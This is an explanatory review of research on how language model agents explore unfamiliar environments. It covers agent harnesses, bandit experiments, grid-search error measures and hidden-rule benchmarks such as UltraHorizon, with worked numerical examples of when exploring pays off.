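# Long-horizon exploration by language model agents in unfamiliar environments

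## What exploring an unfamiliar environment requires of an agent

A language model agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. People use such agents to write software, search the web, do office work and play games. Very often the agent knows how companies and codebases tend to look but has never seen the one it has to work in, and nobody has written a full description of it. It has to learn about this environment by acting, and the actions it uses to explore don't go toward the task itself. Long tasks make this harder, because whether the three-hundredth step is right may depend on a detail from the fifth. Researchers built several tests of agents' ability to explore in this way between 2024 and 2026.

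Suppose a company gives an agent access to a shared drive of several thousand files and asks how much the company paid suppliers in March. A spreadsheet near the top, called "march_payments", leaves out the Lisbon office, which keeps its own ledger in a folder called "Lisboa". Someone in accounts once wrote this arrangement down in a short text file, but the request does not mention it. The separate recording of Lisbon's payments is a hidden rule, meaning a regularity of the environment that the agent must infer because no one has told it. An agent that opens the spreadsheet, adds up the column and reports the sum will give a wrong answer after three steps.

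### The loop and the software around it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program assembles a prompt from the instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a command, such as listing a folder's contents. If the model returns a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message.

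In this design the model keeps nothing between calls, so it can use what the agent has learned about the shared drive only if the program includes it in the text it sends. The software that passes observations to the model, runs its actions and controls what it remembers is called the harness, and it considerably affects how well an agent explores. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. A low score may therefore reflect a harness that discarded information the agent needed. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) instead calls the software that runs the loop the scaffold, and uses "harness" for the software that sets up the environment and grades the result. The full record of one run, with every observation and action, is called its trajectory.

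The growing prompt is limited by the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) the model can handle in one call. Bolin notes that this maximum covers both input and output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill the window. Codex handles this through compaction, in which the harness replaces the history with a shorter version once the token count passes a threshold, and the run continues.

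Compaction requires choosing what to discard before knowing what will matter. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) warns that an overly aggressive summary can drop subtle details whose importance becomes clear only later. On the shared drive, the agent might list the top-level folders at step 4 and see "Lisboa" among thirty other names. A summary at step 150 would reasonably leave it out. The agent can write notes to a file outside the window and reread them later, but it still has to guess what is worth writing down. A bigger window helps only partly. Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the text in the window grows, though the decline is more gradual in some models than in others.

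### Acting on part of the picture

The drive's state consists of every file and its contents. The agent never sees that whole state, only the output of one command at a time, and it has to act on the pieces it has collected. This condition is called partial observability. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) uses the standard mathematical form for such problems, the partially observable Markov decision process. The paper lists its parts as a goal in ordinary language, a set of possible observations, a set of possible actions, a function that gives the effect of each action on the environment, and a reward.

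*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent's history at step t as H<sub>t</sub> = (o<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>, …, o<sub>t</sub>), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. The agent's policy is a rule that maps this history and the goal g to the next action. When the run ends, the trajectory τ gets a reward R(τ, g) of 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not.

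The history matters because two agents looking at the same screen may need to do different things. Suppose both have just listed the finance folder. The one that has already read the text file about Lisbon should now go to the other ledger, while the one that hasn't may do best to open that file. *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) represents this difference as a belief, which is the probability the agent should assign to each possible value of the unknown thing, given its history. The paper proves that for any number of steps d, there is a task in which a policy that uses its belief always succeeds, while any policy that looks only at the visible state succeeds with probability at most 2<sup>1−d</sup>, or 1 in 512 for ten steps. These tasks were built for the purpose, and mistakes do less damage on most real drives, but there too each step that depends on earlier learning is another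 chance to go wrong.

The horizon, the number of dependent steps over which the agent must act and remember, is therefore important. A thousand unrelated questions about the drive are separate short tasks, but reconciling a year of accounts is a single long task because the treatment of December depends on a convention found in January.

Agents can learn about a file system without opening every file. Anthropic observes that file sizes suggest complexity, naming conventions hint at purpose, and timestamps can stand in for relevance, so an agent can build its understanding layer by layer. These cues take little effort to check and are often good, but they mislead the agent in the March example, where the wrong file has the best name.

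### What a look around is worth

Exploration means acting to learn how the environment works, while giving up some immediate progress. Exploitation means acting on what the agent already believes in order to make progress now. A probe is one action or query that the agent chooses for the information it will return. Many actions both explore and exploit, so the distinction depends on why the agent acts. For example, opening the spreadsheet yields most of the March payments and also shows which columns the company uses.

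A small example shows when exploring is worthwhile. An agent has N steps and picks option A or option B at each one. It knows that A gives a reward of 0.5. B gives either 0.7 every time or 0.1 every time, with equal probability, and a single try reveals which. B's expected reward is 0.4, less than A's, so an agent that maximizes only its expected reward on the current step always picks A and collects 0.5N over N steps.

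An agent that tries B once earns 0.4 on average on that first step. Afterwards it takes whichever option is better. Half the time B pays 0.7, and half the time the agent goes back to A for 0.5, so it averages 0.6 a step. Its total over N steps is 0.4 + 0.6(N − 1), which is 0.1(N − 2) more than the 0.5N it would earn by always choosing A. The last column of the table adds a third agent, which tries B once and then goes back to A regardless of the result.

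| Steps (N) | Never tries B | Tries B once, then takes the better option | Tries B once, then ignores the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 25.0 | 29.8 | 24.9 |

With one step left, trying B is a mistake. With two steps left the agent breaks even, and with ten it comes out 0.8 ahead. The agent gives up 0.1 only once, when it tries B, but benefits at every later step, so exploring is worth more over a longer horizon. The agent should also try B early. With ten steps in all, trying B at step 5 instead of step 1 lowers the expected total from 5.8 to 5.4, and waiting until step 9 lowers it to 5.0, the same as never trying B.

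Uncertainty alone does not make a probe worthwhile. If B in the example instead yielded either 0.45 or 0.35, the average would still be 0.4 and the agent would still be unsure, but neither result would make it leave A. Trying B would lose 0.1 on average without improving any later choice, however long the horizon. Nath and colleagues argue more generally that the value of a question depends on what the agent already knows, what remains uncertain, and whether the answer would change what it does next. For example, an agent explores badly if it reads every file on the drive before adding up one column.

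Psychologists have used the same logic to study people. In the Horizon Task, which Wilson and colleagues developed, participants choose between two options with unknown payoffs. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that a participant with six choices has reason to try the lesser-known option early, because they can use what they learn in later choices, which a participant with only one choice cannot do. In ecology, *The Exploration-Exploitation Dilemma* (Berger-Tal, Nathan and colleagues, 2014) modelled an exploration strategy that could vary over time and found that it passed through four phases: establishing knowledge, accumulating it, maintaining it and exploiting it.

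The two-option example is easier than a real environment in several ways. One try reveals an option's payoff, whereas with noisy payoffs the agent would need several tries and a rule for deciding when to stop. None of the agent's actions are irreversible. Most importantly, the agent knows that B exists and what its payoff might be. On the shared drive, nobody has listed the options, and the agent cannot calculate the value of opening a folder if it doesn't know that the folder might change its answer.

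### Getting information and then doing something with it

In the table, the agent that tries B and ignores the result does worse than the agent that never tries B. Exploration hurts performance unless the agent benefits from what it finds, which requires four steps to succeed.

1. **Obtaining evidence.** The agent takes an action whose result bears on the question. On the drive, it opens the text file about Lisbon, or at least lists the folder that contains it.
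2. **Noticing that an observation matters.** The text is now in the context window, surrounded by a great deal of other text. The agent has to connect a remark about an office in Portugal with a request for a total.
3. **Retaining it.** The fact has to survive until the agent needs it, through further tool calls and perhaps through compaction.
4. **Using it.** When the agent adds up the payments, it has to include the second ledger. An agent can have the remark in its notes and still total one spreadsheet.

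A rough calculation shows how reliable the agent must be for trying B to be worthwhile. Suppose the agent tries B and, with probability q, notices the result, retains it and uses it; otherwise it falls back on A. The gain over N steps becomes 0.1q(N − 1) − 0.1. With ten steps, trying B helps only if q exceeds one in nine, which is not demanding. With three steps, q has to exceed one half. If noticing, retention and use each succeed 80% of the time, q is about 0.51, so an agent that is fairly reliable at all three only just benefits from trying B on a three-step task.

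All four failures end in a wrong total, so a test must be designed carefully to tell them apart. Engländer and colleagues separate the first step from the later ones by counting how often highly relevant information reaches the agent's context and, separately, how often the agent then opens or runs what it found. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that must gather their own evidence with agents that also keep evidence they did not have to request. If the second group does much better, the problem was in obtaining evidence. Knowing which step failed helps in choosing a fix, since improving an agent's memory won't help if it never opened the file.

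### How much the agent is told

Researchers often describe exploration as autonomous or without explicit supervision. These phrases cover quite different situations, and instructions in the prompt can remove much of the difficulty of exploring.

In the first degree, the agent knows that it should explore and what kind of rule it is looking for. Wang and colleagues give their agents the definitions of four families of rule and a tool for testing cases that the agents design. The agents do not know which family applies, which inputs matter, or whether the rule will change partway through, and they decide how much to test. In the shared drive example, the equivalent prompt would be "Some offices keep separate ledgers. Find out which."

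In the second degree, the agent is told only to explore. Ye and colleagues place agents in an environment with no task and ask them to gather as much useful information as they can within 100 steps. The agent has to work out what might be worth knowing, but it does know that its job is to find things out.

In the third degree, the agent has only its task. Engländer and colleagues mostly test agents this way, asking them to fix a bug or complete some errand and leaving them to notice for themselves that something unexpected in the environment deserves a closer look. The March request also belongs here, as do most requests that people make of agents at work, because a person who knew about the Lisbon ledger would probably have mentioned it. Success in the first degree is weak evidence of success in the third, because the prompt there already contains the question.

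All of this concerns what the agent is told during a run, not how its developers trained it. An agent given only its task may still explore well if its training rewarded exploration.

### Why task reward gives little credit for information

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the actions that led to high scores more probable. Unlike training on worked examples, this doesn't show the model the right action. The reward scores only what the model did, so the model must also try different behaviors during training to find better ones. Trying varied behavior across thousands of training runs is also called "exploration", and it is easy to confuse with looking around the drive within a single run, which the trained model may or may not do.

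Language model agents are usually trained with a task reward, which the agent gets only for completing the task. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes runs of 10 to more than 100 turns with one such reward at the end. The training algorithm then has to determine which of those turns deserve the credit. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), runs the model several times on the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In its basic form, it then applies that one number to every action in the run, whether or not that action helped.

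Suppose eight runs attempt the March total and two get it right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each action in the successful runs gets +1.73 and each action in the failed runs gets −0.58. If one of the failed runs found the text file about Lisbon and opened the second ledger, but then added the numbers incorrectly, training still makes opening that text file slightly less likely. A successful run may have looked through the marketing photographs needlessly, and those actions get +1.73 too. If all eight runs fail, every action gets zero, so the model learns nothing even from the run that came closest.

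Some of this is noise, which averages out over enough runs, but averaging cannot recover information that the total reward lacks. Nath and colleagues prove that when decisions of different worth can lead to the same total reward, any estimate of a turn's worth based only on that total must be in error. One of their test environments is a game of finding a secret number by asking questions. Asking whether a number from 1 to 100 is even eliminates 50 candidates, and asking again eliminates none. If an agent asks twice and then wins, an estimate based on the total reward gives both questions the same credit. Their own method instead scores each turn, mainly by the fraction of remaining candidates it eliminates. This is possible because the candidates in that game can be counted, unlike those on a shared drive.

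Partial observability also makes it harder to judge an action's effect. Zhang shows that when a hidden condition influences both what the agent does and how things turn out, it may be impossible to tell from the text of the run and its reward even whether an action helped or hurt. The direct way to find out is to restore the environment to exactly the same state and try the alternative, which is feasible for a copy of a drive but much less so for a live website.

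Reward can also be biased against exploration, and averaging over more runs does not remove this bias. In *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) illustrate this chicken-and-egg problem with a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot has a reason to look for the ingredients only if it already knows how to cook with them, but it can learn to cook only if it can already find them. Early in training it can do neither. Even when it finds every ingredient, it cooks a bad meal, and it learns from the low reward not to search that way again. The last column of the table shows the same problem. An agent that cannot yet use what it learns collects 4.9 over ten steps if it tries B and 5.0 if it does not, so the reward discourages it from trying B, even though doing so would be worth 5.8 once it could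 use what it learned.

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) argues that an agent trained purely to maximize reward will learn to seek information, without a separate reward for exploring, under three conditions: the environment recurs, so that early information stays useful; the agent has memory; and training can connect gathering information with a reward much later. This is compatible with the chicken-and-egg problem, since Liu and colleagues accept that training on task reward alone can in principle produce the best exploration, but object that it tends to get stuck in practice. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often the three conditions hold. The third looks the most doubtful for language model agents when their only reward is a 0 or 1 after a hundred turns. The first depends on how developers set up the training tasks: if every run uses a fresh drive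 and stops at the first answer, what the agent learns about the drive can help only during the rest of that run. Ye and colleagues think that agents trained on task reward mostly learn premature exploitation instead, their term for committing to a plan before learning enough about the environment.

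## Choosing among a few options and searching small hidden maps

Premature exploitation is easiest to see in an environment with very little to explore. In a multi-armed bandit, the agent repeatedly picks one of a few options, each with an unknown payoff rate. The choice between A and B in the previous section was a bandit without noise. The bandits below have noisy payoffs, so an option that succeeds 60% of the time can fail on its first three tries.

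### A bonus for the less-tried option

Researchers had good algorithms for bandits long before they had language models. One of them, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, computes a score for each option and picks the option with the highest:

score = mean + √(2 ln t / n)

Here the mean is the option's average payoff so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it, and t is the number of tries across all options. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as the agent tries the option more.

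Suppose an agent has made ten tries, two of one option with a mean of 0.5 and eight of another with a mean of 0.6. With the bonuses added, the less-tried option scores 0.5 + 1.52 = 2.02 and the other scores 0.6 + 0.76 = 1.36, so the rule picks the option with the lower average. If that average stays at 0.5, the rule picks this option five times in a row and then switches. It never stops picking an option permanently, because the bonus of an unpicked option keeps growing with ln t.

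A greedy agent, which always picks the option with the best average so far, can abandon the best option after one bad result. Suppose one of five options succeeds 60% of the time, the other four succeed 40% of the time, and the agent starts by trying each once. The best option fails on that first try with probability 0.4, and at least one of the others succeeds with probability 0.87. Both happen in about 35% of runs, and the greedy agent then never tries the best option again because its average stays at zero.

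### GPT-4 and the buttons

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave this five-option problem to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, mostly in runs of 100 rounds. They built 32 prompts by combining five either-or choices: whether the options were buttons or advertisements, whether the prompt hinted at the need to balance exploring and exploiting, whether it listed every past round or summarized each option's count and average, whether the model could reason before answering, and whether it had to give one option or a probability for each. GPT-4 was expensive to run, so they tried it on only ten representative set-ups in the main test, with ten runs of each.

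The one set-up that explored reliably was GPT-4 with the hint, the summary and a repeated instruction to reason step by step. Most of the others had what the paper calls suffix failures, in which the agent never picks the best option again after some early point. A longer run doesn't fix this, because the agent gets no new evidence about a button it doesn't press. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 failed this way in more than 60% of 20 runs of 500 rounds. In two set-ups that asked for probabilities, GPT-4 instead kept pressing all the buttons about equally often and made little use of what it had learned.

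The summary helped the agent choose the best button. In 40 longer runs of the successful set-up, the agent failed to choose that button at any point in the second half 3% of the time. This rose to 12% when the researchers replaced the summary with the raw list of rounds, although the list contains the same information.

Rewards alone would not have shown any of this. On a scale where 0 means always pressing a worse button and 1 means always pressing the best, the plain prompt had a median reward of 0.63 over 100 rounds, while the successful set-up had only 0.47. Agents with the plain prompt tended to settle on one button early, and those that happened to choose the best one did very well. The harm from settling early becomes clear only over longer runs, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues counted suffix failures instead of relying on reward.

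These models date from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The sensitivity to wording lasted a little longer. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 with two prompts, one about "pulling" the best option and one about "finding out" which option was best. The second wording improved exploration markedly. With it, GPT-4 came close to the classical algorithms when two options' success rates differed by at least 0.4, but struggled when they differed by 0.2.

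### Supplying the arithmetic

If an algorithm solves the problem, a developer can include some of the algorithm's calculations in the model's prompt. Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) tried this in *EVOLVE* with Gemini 1.5 and the smaller Gemma models, on 16 bandits with 5 or 20 options. They scored each set-up by its win rate, the share of comparisons with other set-ups in which it earned significantly more. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a win rate of 45.5% with the raw history and 60.0% with a summary. The win rate was 59.6%, no better than with the summary, when the prompt gave each option's average and UCB bonus and the model only had to add the two numbers and pick the option with the largest sum. The UCB algorithm had a win rate of 90.6%.

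The supplied numbers helped much more when the best choice depended on the situation, as in recommending films to different users, where they raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's win rate from 7.1% to 64.3%. Nie and colleagues also trained the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate records of UCB's choices, which raised its win rate on the ordinary bandits to 65.6%, above that of the untrained Pro model. Without this training, Flash barely learned during a run. With a summarized history, it had picked the best option 9.3% of the time by step 100 and 10.7% by step 1,000, while UCB went from 32.7% to 65.0%.

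A poor bandit score can mean that the agent gathered too little evidence or misread what it had. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) therefore tested exploring and exploiting separately. Reasoning models were the most promising at exploiting, though still too slow or expensive for many practical uses. Tools and summaries substantially improved the performance of non-reasoning models. Some of the apparent failure to explore in the earlier experiments may therefore have been difficulty reading a table of noisy results.

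### Choosing between two peers

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, July 2026) studies delegation as a bandit problem. An agent had to pass simple arithmetic questions to either peer A, which answered correctly 60% of the time, or peer B, which did so 50% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 runs of 50 rounds.

A good explorer would pick A in most rounds and check B now and then, and UCB did roughly that. In many runs, though, the language model agent gave nearly all 50 questions to one peer, and sometimes that peer was B. The prompt had listed each peer's attempts and success rate and warned that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. A similar prompt worked for GPT-4 in 2024, so a summary and a hint are not enough in general.

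Ending up with B is weak evidence of bad exploration at these odds, though. Even an agent that tried each peer 25 times would see B ahead about one time in five. Better evidence is that the agents hardly checked the other peer, and that some did badly when the gap was wide. With A at 10% and B at 50%, Qwen2.5-7B still often gave A nearly all the questions. GPT-5 spread its choices more than the other two in several settings, but it also often settled after very little testing. GPT-5 was a 2025 model, so the experiment does not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would behave.

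Choi and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B lacked a strategy or failed to carry one out. They set the peers' success rates to 60% and 40% and counted the runs in which the agent chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. This happened in 50% of runs with the ordinary prompt, 23.3% when the prompt included the UCB formula, and none when an external calculator supplied the scores. The model could act on correct scores but could not reliably compute them. An agent that can run code could calculate the scores itself, if it thinks to do so.

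### Counting wasted moves on a hidden map

An agent searching a map has to travel to what it wants to learn about and remember where it has been, whereas in a bandit every option is one step away. Sasso and colleagues tested the same older models on a 5×5 grid with a reward in an unknown square. The models often went back to squares they had already searched, and explicitly telling them to consult the record of visited squares only partly fixed this.

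*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, April 2026) proposed a way to tell from an agent's moves alone whether it was failing to explore or failing to exploit. The agent moves around a grid and learns about a cell only by entering it. Some cells contain tasks, and a task may require the agent to complete other tasks first. When the agent finds a task, it learns which tasks come before and after it, but not where they are. The tasks have random four-character names, so general knowledge doesn't help. A run succeeds if the agent completes the goal task in at most three times as many moves as there are open cells.

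After each move, a program works out where the agent could usefully have been heading. A task is ready if the agent knows the task's location and has completed its prerequisites.

| Situation | Useful destinations | A wasted move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No task is ready | Unvisited cells next to visited ones | Exploration error |
| The goal task is ready | The goal's cell | Exploitation error |
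| Other tasks are ready, no unvisited cells remain | Cells with ready tasks | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are ready, unvisited cells remain | Either kind | Both |

A move is wasted if it neither enters a useful cell nor shortens the path to one. This check misses an agent that paces back and forth between two useful cells, since every step takes it closer to one of them. The program therefore also keeps a "stale score" for the stretch since the agent last entered a new cell or completed a task. The score adds up three things:

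- closed loops, computed as the number of distinct passages walked, minus the number of distinct cells visited, plus one;
- each use of a passage beyond the second;
- each visit to a cell beyond the second.

When there are several useful destinations, a move that raises the stale score is an error even if it shortens a path. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and goes up, back, down and back again. The fourth move is an error because it brings the agent to the middle for the third time. If the agent keeps pacing, each further move is also an error. Backing out of a dead end once is not an error. The measure misses some wasted moves. An agent that walks around a block of four cells makes an error when it closes the loop, but the first three moves of a second lap are not counted as errors, although they reveal nothing.

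Each error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of moves on which that kind of action was useful. Park and colleagues tested 13 models, from GPT-4.1 nano to Claude Opus 4.6. Across the models, the logarithm of exploration error accounted for nearly all the variation in success rate (R² = 0.947), while the logarithm of exploitation error accounted for almost none (R² = 0.006). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the best models of spring 2026, succeeded in every run.

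### Is exploration error just failure under another name?

Exploration error is defined without reference to success, and the two measures can rank models differently. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 had a much higher exploration error than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (0.297 against 0.172) but succeeded more often (63% against 52%). Still, the test's design links the two measures closely enough that a strong correlation between them is not very surprising.

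An agent cannot complete the goal without finding it and its prerequisite tasks. An agent that searches systematically, backing out of each dead end, can see the whole map in at most two moves per cell. That leaves about one move per cell in the budget for finishing the tasks, so a good explorer will fail only if it is quite bad at exploitation. Failure also produces exploration errors, because a successful run stops at the goal, but an agent stuck with cells still to find keeps wandering until the budget runs out, and many of those moves count as errors.

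The low R² for exploitation, 0.006, also comes partly from the design. As Park and colleagues point out, an agent that explores too little can fail with a low exploitation error, because it rarely has a ready task to mishandle. The low R² doesn't show that exploitation is unimportant, even on these maps. The 13 models also differ greatly in overall ability, and the stronger ones may both explore better and succeed more for that reason.

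Experiments that changed the agent's behavior are better evidence. Adding a one-sentence instruction to prioritize exploration raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 63% to 80%, and a sentence favoring exploitation lowered it to 50%. In another experiment, the harness added a running summary of visited cells, reachable unvisited cells and ready tasks. Success rose from 52% to 89% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and from 63% to 93% for GPT-4.1. The summary contained only information the agent had already seen. It also reduced exploitation errors, so the gains can't be attributed entirely to better exploration.

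*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) isolates exploration by measuring the most reward an agent could have obtained from the states it found. An agent that finds everything but then fails the task still gets full credit for exploring. This seems to separate exploration from exploitation more cleanly than counting wasted moves does, though it reveals less about where in a run the agent went wrong.

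Results on newer models are mixed. *MNIST-PRO* (August 2026) has agents search a canvas that hides a handwritten digit. Claude-5-Fable searched the most thoroughly, uncovering 82.0% of the digit's strokes at the second level with a text record of its search, and it seldom revisited the same areas. GPT-5.6-Terra took 61.4 moves at that level and had a revisit rate of 46.1%, even though the harness gave it a grid map. The benefit of a map also varied between models. The map cut Gemini-3.6-Flash's revisit rate at the first level from 16.3% to 6.1%, but Claude-5-Fable uncovered slightly less of the digit with the map than with text.

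### Good single choices and poor learning across trials

In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) tested how well models choose informative actions separately from how well they use evidence over time. The version published in 2025 covers models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Their simpler environment, Feature World, contains objects with features such as color and shape, and a hidden rule determines which objects give a reward. Suppose the rule depends on a single feature and a blue cube gives no reward. That rules out both blue and cube, so trying a red cube next would test only red. A red sphere is a better choice because it would test red and sphere together. The agent succeeds if it finds a rewarding object within the number of steps a perfect explorer might need in the worst case. It doesn't have to state the rule, so the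 test measures how well it chooses actions, not what it concludes from them.

With single-feature rules, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and both sizes of Gemini 2.5 matched or nearly matched the perfect explorer, however many colors there were. Rules that required two features at once, such as blue and cube, were harder because trying a blue cube without success eliminates only that combination. Most models did clearly worse on these rules, and ChatGPT-4o did no better than random choice when there were more than seven colors. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed close to optimal.

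Alchemy, the harder environment, is a game in which potions change stones according to a hidden chemistry. The agent plays a series of trials, and what it learns about the chemistry in one trial can help it in the next. Each action also changes the state the agent faces next. The models struggled to improve from trial to trial. Gemini 2.5 did best, followed by Claude 3.7, with ChatGPT-4o and o4-mini behind. When Sawyer and colleagues prompted the models to summarize their observations at regular intervals, they began to improve across trials.

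Sawyer and colleagues conclude that these agents have more difficulty combining knowledge over time than choosing an informative action in the moment. The comparison between the two environments doesn't establish this alone, because they differ in more than length. Alchemy also has more complicated rules than Feature World, and its actions have lasting effects. The effect of summarizing is stronger evidence. The agent already had its observations in the context window but learned from them only after restating them in a more usable form, so it had been failing to notice what mattered or to use it.

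This also explains how an agent can make good single choices but do poorly over a long sequence. The best next test depends on what the agent has already ruled out. In Feature World, that is a short list of colors and shapes. In Alchemy, the agent has to infer how the chemistry works from many past results. If it infers wrongly or not at all, a choice that looks sensible on its own may test something the agent could already have known. Over hundreds of steps, agents can also fixate on an early assumption and keep choosing actions that make sense only if it is true. The Alchemy results stop at models from 2025, so it is unknown whether models from late 2026 would infer how the chemistry works without a prompt to summarize.

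## Finding hidden rules over hundreds of steps

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has three environments in which the agent's whole task is to work out the rules and state them, whereas an agent in Feature World could succeed without stating the rule. The agent experiments, then submits one written account of what it has worked out, which a second language model grades out of 100. A standard run takes more than 60 tool calls, and the longest set-up averages more than 400.

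In Mystery Grid, the agent walks around a 10×10 grid of letters and has to work out what each of five letters does to its score or energy. In Sequence Exploration, it enters two five-letter strings, sees the output of each of five transformations in a fixed chain, and has to describe all five. In the Alien Genetics Laboratory, it crosses organisms that carry three copies of each gene instead of two. It has to work out how they inherit size, color and shell shape, and which combination of shell genes is lethal. All three environments include a notebook and a Python interpreter.

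The prompts include substantial hints. In Mystery Grid, the agent is told that every letter has a consistent effect, that the effect may depend on position, energy, step count or number of visits, and that it should test each letter several times. A lack of instructions to explore therefore can't explain poor performance.

### Isolating one letter

These are the rules the agent has to find:

| Letter | Effect of stepping on it |
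|---|---|
| A | +2 points if the step count is a multiple of 3, otherwise −1 |
| B | +3 points in the outer two rows or columns |
| C | +1 point on odd-numbered visits to a C, nothing on even-numbered ones |
| D | With energy below 10: −2 points and +10 energy. Otherwise: +1 point |
| E | Column number minus row number, in points |

Each move uses 1 energy. A round starts with 20 energy and ends when the energy runs out or after 30 steps. The agent can start again on a new random grid up to 20 times. Each square works once, then turns into an X that does nothing.

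Only one letter acts per move, so the agent can easily see what a letter just did, but finding the condition is hard. Suppose the agent reaches its first A on step 3 and gains 2 points, then reaches a second on step 5 and loses 1. A might add points on steps that are multiples of 3, or on odd-numbered visits, as C does. After step 6, the agent is next to a third A. Moving onto it immediately, on step 7, would gain 2 points under the visit rule and lose 1 under the step rule, so the result would eliminate one of them. If the agent first goes back a square and returns, it reaches the A on step 9, when it would gain 2 points under either rule, so the result can't show which is right.

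Energy is harder to rule out. In the first round, energy is 20 minus the number of steps, so "the step count is a multiple of 3" and "energy is 17, 14, 11 and so on" make identical predictions. An agent can separate them by stepping on a D with energy below 10. This adds 10 energy without adding extra steps, so the multiples of 3 then fall on different energy levels. Understanding part of D therefore helps the agent be sure about A.

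Other rules are easy to half-learn. B gives +3 on 64 of the 100 squares, so an agent that tries B on three random squares has about a one in four chance of getting +3 every time and concluding that it always will. An agent that restarts within the first ten moves never has less than 10 energy, so D appears to always give +1. The grader awards 20 points for each letter, but nothing for descriptions that leave out the condition, such as "sometimes +2, sometimes −1".

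### Scores of 2025 models, and of people

Luo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B. The best model averaged 14.33, and 33 human participants averaged 26.52. Luo and colleagues presented a version with a slightly different title at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Its abstract reports the same run lengths and gap between agents and people.

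The people didn't do well either. They averaged 25.88 in Mystery Grid (1.3 letters out of five), 24.29 in Sequence Exploration and 47.50 in the genetics laboratory. The overall average of 26.52 fits these scores if 17, 14 and 2 people took part in the three environments respectively, so the genetics score may come from only two people.

In one set-up the agents had to use a fixed budget of 50 steps (25 crosses in the laboratory) before answering. In the other they could answer at any time, and they often stopped early. In Sequence Exploration the five models averaged 18 to 25 tool calls when free to choose, compared with 54 to 99 under the fixed budget. They did very little experimenting for a task with five chained transformations, and Qwen3's score there fell by 6.44 points.

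Still, it's not clear that stopping early was usually what hurt the agents. DeepSeek-V3 cut its tool calls in the laboratory from 71 to 12 and scored slightly higher. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could choose when to stop, it gained about 4 points in both Mystery Grid and the laboratory while making fewer tool calls, 72 instead of 79 in Mystery Grid and 33 instead of 69 in the laboratory. Luo and colleagues think the fixed budget had been too tight for it, but it can hardly have gained by exploring for longer when it made fewer calls. More likely, these agents got little out of their later experiments.

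### Locked in, or not able?

Luo and colleagues trace the failures to two root causes. In-context locking means that the agent settles into a pattern or assumption early in the run and keeps to it. Capability gaps are weaknesses in reasoning, planning, memory or tool use that would cause trouble even without a bad start. The researchers read trajectories to define eight kinds of error, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro label the runs.

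| Error | Root cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive looping | Locking | DeepSeek-V3 keeps crossing blue organisms with white ones |
| Premature convergence | Both | GLM-4.5 generalizes from a few tests |
| Incoherent planning | Capability | Qwen3 removes organisms 11–20, then plans to cross 14 with 15 |
| Misaligned tool use | Both | DeepSeek-V3 asks to move in the direction "stay", gets an error, and asks again over 100 messages later |
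| Memory issues | Capability | Kimi K2 enters AAAAA three times, although each string needs two different letters |
| Uncontrolled experiments | Capability | DeepSeek-V3 crosses organisms in numerical order: 4 with 5, 6 with 7, 8 with 9 |
| Error propagation | Both | GLM-4.5 repeatedly attempts crosses when the laboratory is full |
| Mis-modeling the environment | Capability | The agent's predictions keep failing and it does not revise its picture of the rules |

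In the looping case, DeepSeek-V3 crossed a blue organism with a white one six times in a row, and after each cross it wrote nearly the same note, that the results confirmed "incomplete dominance or co-dominance". In fact, blue is completely dominant over white. Crossing white with white and blue with blue would have been much more informative, because two white parents have only white offspring, while two blue parents can have white ones.

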